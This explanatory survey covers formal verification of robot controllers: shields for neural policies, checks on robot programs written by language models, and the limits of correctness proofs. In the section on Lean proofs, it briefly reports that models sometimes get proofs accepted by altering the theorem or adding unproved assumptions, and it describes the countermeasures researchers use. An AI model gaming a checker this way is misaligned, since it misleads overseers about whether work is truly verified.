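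The degree of the invariant affects both whether verification succeeds and how long it takes. For the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues found no invariant of degree 2 within two hours, but verification with degree 4 took 23 seconds. For the platoon, degree 2 took about three minutes and degree 4 took nine, but degree 8 timed out. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 15 terms with two variables and 4,845 with sixteen. At degree 8, a polynomial with sixteen variables has up to 735,471 terms.

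When the controlled system changes, synthesizing a new shield can be faster than training a new network. After Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole in a cart-pole system by 15 centimeters, synthesizing a shield for the existing network took four minutes, while training a new network of the same size took at least 25. The new proof still requires a model of the system with the longer pole.

### Safety during training

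A shield that engineers build after training can't prevent accidents during training, when a network tries many bad actions. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, therefore use one from the start. Their method, REVEL, begins with a hand-written program g and an invariant φ that proves it safe. It then repeats three steps:

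1. *Lift.* Train a network f to imitate g, and let it control the robot inside a shield made from g and φ.
2. *Update.* Improve f by policy gradient. This can't make the robot unsafe, because the proof doesn't depend on f.
3. *Project.* Find a program that imitates the shielded network and is provably safe. This program and its invariant form the next shield.

REVEL is essentially PROPEL with a safety requirement in the projection step. Its shields use linear formulas for different regions, and projection can split a region in two and fit a formula to each part. To fit a formula, REVEL computes a range of coefficients that are all safe, adjusts the current coefficients so that the formula matches the network more closely, and moves them back into the range if they have left it.

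On the bridge, the program u = −k·x keeps |x| ≤ 1 invariant for any k between 0.3 and 1.9. If imitating the network would give k = 0.2, projection changes it to 0.3. REVEL can verify a whole range of programs at once using abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If k is between 0.5 and 1, then 1.1 − k is between 0.1 and 0.6, so from any state with |x| ≤ 1 the robot ends up at most 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 meters from the center. The calculated ranges can be too wide but never too narrow, so the method may reject a safe program but won't accept an unsafe one.

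Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL on ten tasks with DDPG, the algorithm behind the racing networks, and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep the expected number of safety violations below a limit. Both DDPG and CPO violated the safety specification during training on eight of the ten tasks. In a car-racing task, DDPG averaged 4,956 violations per training run and CPO averaged 22. REVEL's final policies performed about as well as DDPG's or better on seven of the ten tasks.

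Updating the shield during training improved REVEL's performance on four tasks, two of them by a lot, compared with a version that kept its original shield throughout. In one task, a car has to follow another as closely as possible. The car trained with the original shield braked early and left a large gap, while REVEL's car got closer before braking and still avoided a crash. Cars trained with DDPG and CPO ran into the car in front.

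Updating the shield is slow. The updates took between 56 seconds and almost eight hours per task, and on eight of the ten tasks they averaged 87 percent of training time. Anderson and colleagues also had to build a worst-case model for each task by hand, replacing curves such as the sine with straight lines above and below them. The safety specifications in these experiments cover only a limited time.

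REVEL's regret bound resembles PROPEL's but has an extra term that grows with the probability that the shield intervenes. When the program chooses the action, the outcome doesn't depend on the network, so the network learns nothing useful from it.

### Lighter shields

A polynomial shield has to predict the next state and evaluate a long formula at every step, which can be a burden on a small drone's computer. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, replace the polynomial with a comparison between two commands. For a quadcopter with attitude angle η and angular velocity ω, the two kinds of shield look like this:

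```
polynomial:    if  8.35·η⁴ − 0.01·η³·ω + … + 6.75·ω − 16.13 > 0  in the predicted next state
               then  −0.12·η − 0.97·ω    else  the network's command

comparison:    k = −0.48·η − 1.29·ω
               if  |network's command − k| > 0.59   then  k   else  the network's command
```

The full polynomial has 15 terms. The comparison is much easier to read and doesn't need the plant model while the robot runs.

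Shi and colleagues' method, Aegis, first finds a linear program it can verify. It then uses Bayesian optimization to choose the threshold (0.59 here) that causes the fewest unnecessary interventions. They report that these shields corrected every unsafe command in their experiments. Compared with Zhu and colleagues' shields, they reduced the added running time by a factor of 2.2, memory by a factor of 3.9 and interventions by a factor of 1.5.

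A safety proof for such a shield must account for the threshold as well as the linear program, because the network can deviate from the program by as much as the threshold. On the bridge, a threshold d allows positions up to 0.5 + d + 0.2 after one step from the edge of the invariant. The robot is sure to stay on the bridge if d is at most 0.3, but with d = 0.5 it could reach 1.2.

Comparing commands is not always more permissive than checking an invariant. At x = 0.8 and with d = 0.3, the comparison accepts actions between −0.78 and −0.18, a much narrower range than the invariant allows. Shi and colleagues' shields may intervene less often because the polynomial invariants they replaced were unnecessarily small.

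### What the early proofs established

The proofs for the racing programs and for VIPER's decision trees vary widely in what they cover:

| Policy | What the proof establishes | Plant model | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing program, pedal | If the last six engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, successive commands differ by less than 0.49 | None | Not reported |
| Racing program, steering | The same for position readings, with commands differing by less than 0.11 | None | Not reported |
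| PROPEL racing program, pedal | If the engine-speed readings change by less than 0.003 in total, successive commands differ by less than 0.63 | None | 0.49 s |
| Tree for simplified Pong, after a repair | The paddle never misses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen | Exact rules of the game | Under 5 s |
| Tree for cart-pole | The pole stays above a set height for the first ten steps, if all four variables start within 0.05 of zero | Linear approximation | 1.5 s |
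| Another tree for cart-pole | The system returns to rest with the pole upright, if all four variables start within 0.03 of zero | Polynomial approximation | 3.9 s |
| Tree for Atari Pong | At each of five states, the action stays the same if every input changes by less than a computed margin | None | Under 3 s per state |

None of the three racing properties refers to the track. A program that never changed its commands would satisfy all of them, even if it drove the car straight into a wall. The researchers also proved that the pedal command stays between −54.53 and 53.03 for normal sensor readings, but the simulator already clips commands to a much narrower range.

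The Pong proof is closer to a guarantee about the whole task. In this version, the player faces a wall, and Bastani and colleagues assume that the ball's vertical speed is at least 1 on a screen 20 units high. They show that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. Applying this result repeatedly shows that the player never loses.

The solver initially found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and misses it. Bastani and colleagues traced this failure to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and they added a condition at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also solved the problem. After either change, the solver proved that the player never loses.

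The cart-pole results are narrower. The proof covers only ten steps, while a perfect score takes 200. The tree that got a perfect score in another version of the task wasn't stable, and neither was its teacher network, because the score only requires the pole not to fall. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained another tree to imitate a classical controller designed for stability. They verified its stability with a Lyapunov function, which resembles a barrier certificate but has to decrease at every moment until the system reaches its goal.

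### Small programs and neural networks

Programs are easier to verify mainly because they are small. The Pong tree has 31 nodes, including 16 leaves, so a solver considers at most 16 cases at each step. Many neural networks also consist of linear pieces. A common type of unit acts as an "if" statement, passing on a positive input and replacing a negative one with zero. A network with three layers of 600 such units therefore contains the equivalent of 1,800 "if" statements, with up to 2¹⁸⁰⁰ combinations of outcomes. Solvers can rule out many combinations without checking them individually, but a proof over several steps must consider the possible cases again at each step.

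Larger programs lose some of this advantage. For Atari Pong, computing the margin at one state took under 3 seconds for VIPER's tree but 36 to 40 seconds for DAgger's tree, which is ten times as large. Polynomials also become unmanageable as variables are added, as in the platoon example. A program that calls a neural network is no easier to verify than the network itself if the property depends on the network's output.

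The published comparisons with neural networks are old, and the three described here come from teams that were presenting alternatives to network verification. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues used the network verifier Reluplex to find the same kind of margin for a network that plays Atari Pong. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. Zhu and colleagues called the network verifiers of 2019 ineffective for proofs over unlimited time. Anderson and colleagues reported in 2020 that leading tools couldn't verify any of the team's networks within half an hour.

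Direct verification has developed since then. Most of the methods in Marzari and colleagues' 2026 survey still check one decision at a time, but Manganaris and colleagues cite methods that learn barrier and Lyapunov functions for neural controllers, and others that track whole sets of reachable states. If a network has few possible inputs, a tool can tabulate its outputs, as BehaVerify did for the drone on a grid.

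A fair comparison would give a program and a network the same plant model, specification and time limit, and a current verifier for each. The older results don't show whether the program or the network would do better, especially on properties of single decisions, such as the smoothness of the racing programs. An engineer with a small network and few state variables may do well to try verifying it directly first, since success would avoid the distillation gap and the need for a shield.

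## Checking robot programs written by language models

Solvers can handle racing programs and decision trees because these consist of a fixed number of comparisons and sums. Language models usually write Python, which is much harder to verify. The Code as Policies program that keeps moving a red block while it is to the left of a blue bowl poses four problems:

- *Loops.* The loop may run any number of times, so a tool can't check the passes one by one. No algorithm can decide for every Python program whether it will ever stop.
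- *Library calls.* The line that moves the block calls grasping and motion software. A proof needs an exact statement of what that software does, which rarely exists.
- *Exceptions.* Almost any line can raise an error, for instance if the detector doesn't find a red block. The program then stops with the arm wherever it happens to be.
- *Perception.* The block's position is a number from a neural network. A tool might prove that the loop ends once this number exceeds the bowl's, but not that the number is where the block really is.

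Researchers avoid these problems by restricting the programming language, checking a simplified version of the program, or checking each plan or action before the robot carries it out.

### A language without loops

In *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees*, Chen, Nie and colleagues (2025) have the model write in a small Robot Skill Language instead of Python. A program is a list of commands such as "forward 2;", "approach table;" and "grasp bottle;", with no loops or conditions. A compiler checks each command against the language's rules and translates the program into Python. If the model writes "forward table;", it gets a message about the wrong parameter type and tries again.

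The tests covered 25 tasks on Tiago, a wheeled robot with an arm. With GPT-4o, 24 programs compiled but only 21 did the task correctly. With a 2-billion-parameter model, 23 compiled and 17 did the task correctly. The "correctness guarantees" in the paper's title cover only the form of the program. For example, "forward 3;" compiles even if the user asked the robot to move backward three meters.

The new language raised the share of usable programs by 53.6 percent on average compared with a system in which the models write Python, but it raised the share that did the task by only 9.6 percent. The strongest models had often written Python that did the right thing in the wrong format, such as a class instead of a function, so the new language mainly removed formatting errors.

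### From Python to an automaton

Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, keep Python's branches and loops but ignore most other details. The designer supplies functions that answer yes-or-no questions about the surroundings, functions that perform actions, and safety rules in temporal logic. The method then works as follows:

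1. The language model writes a program that calls these functions.
2. A parser breaks the program into a syntax tree, and fixed rules turn the tree into a finite automaton.
3. A model checker combines the automaton with a model of the surroundings in which any answer can change at any step, and checks every possible run against the rules.
4. If the checker finds a counterexample, the user can improve the prompt, or fine-tune the model on programs that passed.

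Suppose the program is

```
repeat forever:
    if person ahead:   stop
    else:              drive
```

The checker can prove that whenever the robot sees a person ahead, its next action isn't "drive". It can't prove that the robot never drives while a person is ahead, because in this model someone can step out right after the robot looks.

The endless loop is no longer a problem, because the translation turns it into a cycle through a few states. Each library call becomes a label, and the proof assumes that the perception functions return correct results. The proof doesn't cover speeds or distances, and the translation works only for Python constructs that have a rule. Fine-tuning the model on programs that passed the check made it 30 percent more likely to write programs that meet the specifications. *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models* (2022)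 had earlier applied model checking to controllers derived from a language model's text.

Yang and colleagues also present a theorem meant to save work on long tasks. If two programs each obey a safety rule, and the step from one to the other doesn't break it, the two programs run in sequence should obey it too. This is true of rules about a single moment, such as "never open the gripper above the stairs", but not of every rule about the order of events.

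A kitchen robot might have a rule never to touch bread after touching raw chicken. One program handles chicken, and another fetches a plate and then handles bread. Each program obeys the rule on its own, and going from chicken to plate doesn't break it, so the theorem's conditions hold. But running the first program and then the second breaks the rule. The proof misses this case because it treats the parts before and after the join separately. Combined programs therefore need to be checked again when the rules concern order.

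### Contracts before execution

A correct program can still carry out a dangerous request. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, present SafeGate, which examines the request before any program exists. One of their example commands is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". SafeGate handles a command in these steps:

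1. A language model lists possible hazards, taking into account the command, the scene and the user. It also lists missing information, such as the daughter's age.
2. The system matches each hazard to a template from a library. People wrote the templates, drawing on a safety standard for robots in the home.
3. Fixed rules make the decision. SafeGate rejects commands with severe hazards that it can't prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone. It asks the user if critical information is missing or if a hazard has no template. Otherwise it authorizes the command.
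4. For an authorized command, the system combines the templates into a contract.
5. The SMT solver Z3 checks the robot's plan against the contract, and a monitor keeps checking while the robot runs.

For the coffee, an invented contract could read

```
invariant   the cup tilts by less than 10 degrees
guard       before handing over the cup:   the daughter is seated
abort       if someone comes within 30 cm of the moving arm
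```

An invariant here is a condition that must hold throughout the task. A guard must hold before a particular action, and an abort condition stops the robot immediately. Z3 would reject a plan in which the robot hands over the cup before it has confirmed that the daughter is seated.

The contract can only be as complete as the model's list of hazards. If the list omits the risk of burns, the contract includes no template for burns, and Z3 doesn't check the plan for them. Asking the user about hazards that have no template helps only if those hazards are on the list.

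Obi and colleagues report that, in tests on 230 commands, SafeGate accepted significantly fewer defective commands than earlier systems and still accepted most harmless ones. The benchmark covers only the steps up to the decision whether to accept a command, so it doesn't test the solver.

*SAGE* (2026) describes software that checks individual actions before the robot acts. It compares each action's preconditions with a symbolic record of the situation and repairs the plan if, for example, it would put an object into a closed container. On 38 tasks with four language models, the check blocked 206 invalid actions. On a separate benchmark of 305 tasks, it made plans more valid but no better at meeting the intended goal; a plan that fetches coffee instead of tea, for example, can still satisfy every precondition.

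### Proving that a program always reaches its goal

In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove that a program solves every instance of a task, however large. The tasks are planning problems written in PDDL, a language that describes what each action requires and what it changes. In one of them, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he must tighten some nuts. Spanners lie along the path, and each works only once. The program therefore has him pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut.

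A converter first translates the PDDL description into Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol then receives a strategy in pseudocode, writes it as a Lean program called "solve", and tests it on six small problems. Finally, the model has to prove this theorem:

```
for every start s and goal g that meet the validity conditions:
    each action in solve(s, g) is possible when its turn comes,
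    and g is true after the last action
```

People write the validity conditions. For the spanner task, these include that all the nuts start loose, the path has no cycles, and there are at least as many spanners as nuts. Without the last condition, some instances would have no solution, so the theorem would be false.

The program for each of the 13 tested domains solved its six small problems. For seven domains, the model produced an accepted proof within four attempts. For the other six, its response was that a complete proof was too complex to write at once. Stein and colleagues then had it sketch the proof and fill in the parts separately, which worked for five of the six. Writing the program and proof took 9 to 54 minutes per domain. The model found no proof for the remaining domain, Transport, although the program for it solved every problem in two public test sets.

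Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the language model. But models sometimes get a proof accepted by changing what it proves, for example by redefining a symbol or adding an unproved assumption. Stein and colleagues therefore check that the theorem's wording is unchanged, forbid new notation, allow only Lean's standard axioms, and recheck the finished file from scratch.

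These proofs cover loops and any number of objects, which is more than the other methods here cover. But they apply to symbolic planning, where picking up a spanner always works and the program knows the full situation in advance. The theorem doesn't cover a physical robot that drops a spanner on the one-way path and so might have too few left at the gate.

### Four meanings of "verified"

Papers in this field use "verified" in at least four ways:

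- *A proof over a model.* A model checker, solver or proof checker covers every case that a mathematical model allows. *SAGE* applies a narrow version to one action at a time.
- *A syntax or type check.* The program or formula follows the rules of its language.
- *A set of simulated tests.* Li and Zhao (2025), in *T³ Planner*, have a language model write Python controllers that drive a simulated robot past timed waypoints. Their "motional verification" checks the syntax, runs the controller on a library of typical cases, and scores each path against a temporal-logic formula. If the formula requires half a meter of clearance and the robot comes no closer than 0.7 meters, the score is 0.2. Any negative score sends the controller back for another attempt.
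- *Another language model's opinion.* In *VerifyLLM*, Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025) translate household tasks into temporal logic, but software checks only the formula's syntax. A language model then reads the plan a few steps at a time and decides which steps to keep, move, remove or add.

Vision-language models can be unreliable at detecting whether a robot has succeeded. A survey, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), cites a benchmark on which the best of 13 detectors based on these models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where random guessing would score 0.5.

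Some systems combine several kinds of check. In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) use an SMT solver to check a program against a specification, then combine a language model's confidence in each step with a planner's yes-or-no result. In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) use a language model to approve the specification and a model checker to compare the plan with it.

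| System | Kind of check | What passing means | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Syntax | The program follows the grammar | Researchers |
| Yang and colleagues | Proof | Every run of the automaton obeys the rules | The system's designer |
| Obi and colleagues | Proof | The plan satisfies the contract | People write templates, and a model lists hazards |
| Stein and colleagues | Proof | The program solves every valid instance | People |
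| Li and Zhao | Syntax and simulated tests | The controller passes every case in the library | A model, with checks by people |
| Grigorev and colleagues | Syntax and model opinion | The model finds nothing more to change | A model |
| Ahn and colleagues | Proof, model opinion and planner | The program matches the specification and each step looks feasible | The model that writes the program |
| Zuzuárregui and Carpin | Model opinion and proof | The plan satisfies a formula that another model approved | A separate copy of the model that writes the plan |

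### When the model also writes the specification

A formula can have perfect syntax and still mean the wrong thing. For the instruction "Heat water, add tea, serve", Grigorev and colleagues give the formula

```
F(heat water)  and  F(add tea)  and  F(serve)
```

This requires all three actions to happen eventually, but in any order. A robot that serves an empty cup and then heats the water satisfies it. A formula that captures the order has to nest the operators:

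```
F( heat water  and  F( add tea  and  F(serve) ) )
```

A syntax checker accepts both.

Direct counts of such mistakes are hard to find, but Li and Zhao provide indirect evidence. They reran AutoTAMP, an earlier system in which a language model translates an instruction into a formula and a conventional planner finds a path that satisfies the formula. With GPT-4o as the translator, most failures came from wrong translations. T³ Planner's success rate was 30 to 40 percent higher, but the comparison favors T³ Planner because people had checked its formulas.

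In Ahn and colleagues' system, the same model writes the specification and then the program. The solver can catch a program that departs from the specification, for instance by passing the wrong object to a function. But if the model misinterprets the instruction, the same mistake can end up in both, and the solver will not detect it. Ahn and colleagues report 46.2 percent higher task success than with Code as Policies. The solver probably accounts for only part of the gain, because their robot also explores to find missing information, such as whether a drawer is locked.

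Zuzuárregui and Carpin work on farm robots that drive to trees, take measurements and plant seeds. To try to avoid shared mistakes, they have one copy of Claude Sonnet 4 write the plan and another write the formula for checking it. The first check compares only the number of tasks. GPT-5 then judges whether sample runs that the formula allows match the farmer's request. If it approves, the model checker SPIN tests the plan against the formula.

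This caught a misreading of the request to "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean two, four or some other arrangement of readings. GPT-5 rejected the sample runs, and the model that had written the formula changed its interpretation. Added up over all missions, with five runs each, the results are:

| Missions | Successful runs | Conflicts found | Conflicts resolved |
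|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with precise wording | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 with vaguer wording | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 from farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The conflicts don't give an error rate for the formulas, because the system can't determine whether the formula or the plan is wrong. It assumes that the formula is wrong if GPT-5 rejects it and that the plan is wrong if SPIN rejects it.

The formulas also closely resemble the plans. In Zuzuárregui and Carpin's example, the formula lists the robot's actions in the order it should perform them. Checking a plan against such a formula mostly shows whether two copies of the same model interpreted the request the same way, and both can leave out the same requirement.

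One farmer asked for a row of seeds 300 feet long in a field measuring about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, but planting this row would have taken the robot outside the field. The mission appears to be one of those that succeeded in all five runs. The formulas can't use the operator "always", so a model can't write "always stay in the field", although it could write "stay in the field until the mission is finished".

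Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that a system should also verify constraints that apply to every mission. An engineer could write the boundary rule once by hand instead of relying on a model to include it for each request.

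## What a correctness proof leaves unverified

A proof about a robot is always conditional, whichever tool produced it. Written out, the theorem has this form:

```
if    the robot and its surroundings behave as the plant model describes
and   the sensors are as accurate as the proof assumes
and   every primitive does what its description states
and   the computer runs the program exactly as written, and on time
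then  the specification holds
```

If one of the proof's assumptions is false, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the robot. Even if they all hold, the robot may do something nobody wanted, because the specification may leave out things people care about.

Each assumption can fail in its own way:

- *Dynamics.* The proof for the bridge-crossing robot allows for gusts that move it up to 0.2 meters per step. If the robot starts 0.5 meters from the center line, two gusts of 0.6 in the same direction push it to 0.85 and then to 1.03, which is off the bridge.
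- *Perception.* A laser range finder can see through a glass door and report the distance to the wall behind it. A program that provably stops in front of every reported obstacle will drive into the glass.
- *Primitives.* A proof may assume that "release" leaves a cup standing on the table. If the cup sticks to the gripper's rubber pads and tips over, the next step starts from a situation that the proof excluded.
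- *Timing.* A proof may assume a new decision every 20 milliseconds. If the camera software occupies the processor for 200 milliseconds, the robot repeats its last command for ten steps.
- *Rounding.* Many proofs use exact real numbers, but computers round. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, so a clock that counts tenths of a second can drift. In 1991, the clock of a Patriot missile battery was off by about a third of a second after running for 100 hours, and the battery failed to intercept an incoming missile.
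- *Compiler and hardware.* The proof usually covers the source code, while the robot runs machine code that a compiler made from it. A compiler bug, a flipped bit in memory or a loose motor cable can change the robot's behavior without changing a line of the source.
- *Specification.* A hospital robot that must "never touch a person" can meet this specification while it stands parked in front of a fire exit.

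### A robot that brakes too late

Small errors in two of these assumptions are enough to cause a crash. Suppose a robot drives at 1 meter per second and brakes at 2 meters per second squared. Its stopping distance is

```
v² / (2b)  =  1² / (2 · 2)  =  0.25 m
```

The program brakes as soon as the range finder shows an obstacle 0.30 meters away. If the brakes act immediately and the reading is exact, it is easy to prove that the robot always stops with 5 centimeters to spare.

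On the real robot, 0.1 seconds pass between the reading and the braking. The robot covers another 0.10 meters in that time, so it needs 0.35 meters to stop. The range finder also overstates distances by 0.05 meters. To be safe, the program would have to brake at a reading of 0.40 meters, but it waits until 0.30.

| | True distance when the program brakes | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
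| As the proof assumes | 0.30 m | 0.25 m | Stops 5 cm short |
| Range error only | 0.25 m | 0.25 m | Stops just as it touches |
| Delay only | 0.30 m | 0.35 m | Hits at 0.45 m/s |
| Both | 0.25 m | 0.35 m | Hits at 0.63 m/s |

The code is the same in all four rows, and the proof remains valid. A simulator with instant brakes and perfect sensors wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it is built on the same two assumptions.

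### Program, model and world

Proofs about programs are nearly as old as programs. McCarthy (1989) recalls in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that Alan Turing proved a small program correct in 1948. In the 1980s, the US Defense Department was spending millions of dollars on verification, and two critics asked what such proofs could establish about machines that act in the world.

On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that proving the system's programs correct wouldn't have prevented the mistake. The designers hadn't predicted the moon's reflection, so they would hardly have put it in a specification.

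Smith argues that computers act on the world through models, and every model leaves things out. Traffic lights that detect cars by their metal can miss a bicycle. A light timed for cars can change while a slow tractor is still in the intersection, which Smith once saw happen. A correctness proof shows that the program fits the model. But the program acts in the world, and according to Smith, there was no theory of how the model fits the world.

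A specification can also fail to capture the intention behind a program. In Smith's example, people want peace, the president takes this to require a strong defense, and several steps later a technician has to write a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program may do exactly what the technician intended without helping to bring about peace.

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that algorithms are logical structures, which one can prove things about, while programs are causal models of those structures. He concluded that a general and completely reliable method for guaranteeing what a program will do is impossible even in theory.

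Ten researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) objected in *Editorial Process Verification* that Fetzer was attacking a straw man, because the field had never promised an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware. They also pointed to work that applies formal verification to compilers, operating systems and the hardware itself. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the field, had written as if proofs could deliver such certainty. He added that the properties of a physical system such as a chip can be established only through experience, and never conclusively.

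*Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), a mailing-list post, gives a short refutation of the claim that verifying a running program is impossible. Every program on every computer satisfies a specification that is true whatever happens, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim taken literally, but such a specification rules nothing out. A proof that a robot stops before a wall still needs assumptions about its brakes and sensors, which someone has to test.

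Both sides accepted that a proof alone can't guarantee what a machine will do. They disagreed about how much a conditional guarantee is worth, which depends partly on how often its conditions fail in practice.

### Bugs in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Such systems keep copies of data on several servers and have to keep them consistent when servers crash or messages go missing. The researchers reviewed the code, checked whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others, and ran tests with a tool that duplicates and reorders network messages and causes disk errors. They found 16 bugs:

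| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that each request arrives in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |
| Specification | 2 | A test checked a condition that was always true at that point |
| Verification tools | 3 | A signal from the operating system could make the tool accept incorrect programs |

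None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, even though Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on a search that included them. Protocols are hard to get right, and mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked for the part they covered.

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. One crash happened in code that a tool had generated from a verified program. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a recursive function ran out of memory. The proof showed that the function computes the right list but didn't cover how much memory it uses.

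The other specification bug concerns duplicate requests. IronFleet recognizes them and executes each request only once, but its specification doesn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the behavior by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider the property part of what they meant to prove. With the same omission, a verified robot program that receives commands over a network could execute "forward 10 centimeters" twice and move the robot 20 centimeters.

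This suggests that engineers can test any specification by breaking the program on purpose and checking whether the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables pieces of code automatically. An engineer could do the same to a drone's program by deleting the battery check. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't protect against an empty battery.

The sample is small, with 16 bugs from three research prototypes, and the study didn't cover the operating systems, the core of the verifiers or the hardware. Robots need more connecting code than these servers do, since their programs rely on motor drivers, camera software and object detectors to sense and act, so they may well have more bugs of this kind. The study can't show how many.

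In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post about the study, Jones (2017) argues that verified systems should be compared with systems on which developers spent the same resources using other techniques, such as testing, rather than with unverified systems in general. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) report considerable disagreement over how practical machine-checked proofs are.

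### Whether people can judge a specification

An engineer can measure a delay with a clock. To find out whether a specification is right, someone has to understand what it permits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The specifications controlled a team in a game of capture the flag on a grid, and used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical thresholds and time windows to temporal logic. An invented example is

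```
F[0,20] (at the flag)   and   G[0,30] (distance to red players > 1)
```

The formula requires the robot to reach the flag within 20 steps and stay more than one square away from red players for 30 steps. To win, the robot also has to bring the flag home, but it can satisfy the formula by reaching the flag and staying there. Someone who reads the formula may still picture a robot that brings the flag home.

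Each participant judged 30 cases. In each case, they saw a starting position and a specification, and chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plans that meet it lose. Participants got 45 percent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing.

Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but they were usually wrong about specifications that allowed a loss. Most of those errors were the dangerous kind, in which they accepted the specification as valid. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped after finding one winning plan and didn't consider the other plans that the formula permits.

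Each case used a formula, an English version or a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer English, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher and were very confident whether or not they were right.

The participants had only just learned the game, so experienced operators might do better with a robot they know. But the formulas had only 17 to 49 symbols, fewer than most mobile robots would need. Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that call temporal-logic specifications interpretable, and found 25. None had tested the claim with people other than its authors.

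Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people judge specifications by having them work through examples in *STL*, a follow-up study with 55 participants. Two groups had to draw three winning paths that satisfied a specification before calling it valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. In one of these groups, software checked whether the paths satisfied the specification. A control group answered without drawing paths.

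Overall accuracy was 65 percent, and the three groups didn't differ significantly. There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would give 50 percent, and the result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 45 percent. The comparison between groups may understate the benefit of feedback, because participants in the feedback group could give up after three failed attempts at drawing a path, and their guesses then counted as wrong.

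Language models can write the formulas, which makes checking them more important. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o translated 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, and 49 of the formulas were correct. One incorrect formula required an output to change the moment the system entered a mode, although the original requirement allowed for a delay. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

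Researchers have proposed several ways to help people check that a formula matches its requirement. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the model explain which part of the formula corresponds to which part of the requirement, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. The robot system in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) uses fixed phrases to turn each formula into English and asks the user to confirm it. If the user objects, a language model writes a new formula from the correction.

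Confirming a few steps in order is easier than judging every plan a formula permits, so the English version may help more here than it did in Siu and colleagues' experiment. But it can only show what the formula contains. For an instruction to bring a plush toy to a whiteboard, the model wrote

```
F(A and F(B and F(C and F D)))
```

This specification requires four steps to happen in order but doesn't restrict what happens between them. Even if a user confirms all four steps, the robot could still knock over a lamp on the way.

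People who write success conditions for robot benchmarks make similar mistakes. Li and colleagues cite an analysis finding that about a quarter of OpenRUA's failed episodes involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

### Proofs with room for error

One remedy for wrong assumptions is to prove the specification for a range of delays, errors and disturbances. Stefan Mitsch, André Platzer and colleagues did this for ground robots that avoid obstacles. For a robot driving straight towards a fixed obstacle, a condition of this kind is

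```
measured distance  >  v²/(2b)  +  (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·v)  +  Δ
```

Here v is the speed, b the braking power, ε the longest time between two decisions, A the strongest acceleration during that time, and Δ the largest range error. As long as the condition holds, the robot can safely continue until its next decision. If the robot from the braking example keeps a constant speed, A is zero and the condition gives 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.40 meters. If it might accelerate at 1 meter per second squared before its next decision, the distance increases to 0.46 meters.

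The robot has to leave much more room when a person is moving towards it. Someone walking at 1.5 meters per second covers 0.90 meters during the 0.1-second delay and the half second of braking, so the robot has to start braking when they are 1.30 meters away. Even then, the guarantee is only that the robot will be standing still if they collide, because it can't prevent someone from walking into it.

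A robot that keeps 1.30 meters away from everyone will barely move in a busy corridor. Halving its speed reduces the required distance to 0.69 meters, but the robot then takes longer to reach its destination. Engineers are therefore tempted to choose optimistic values for Δ and ε, and checking the proof won't show whether they did.

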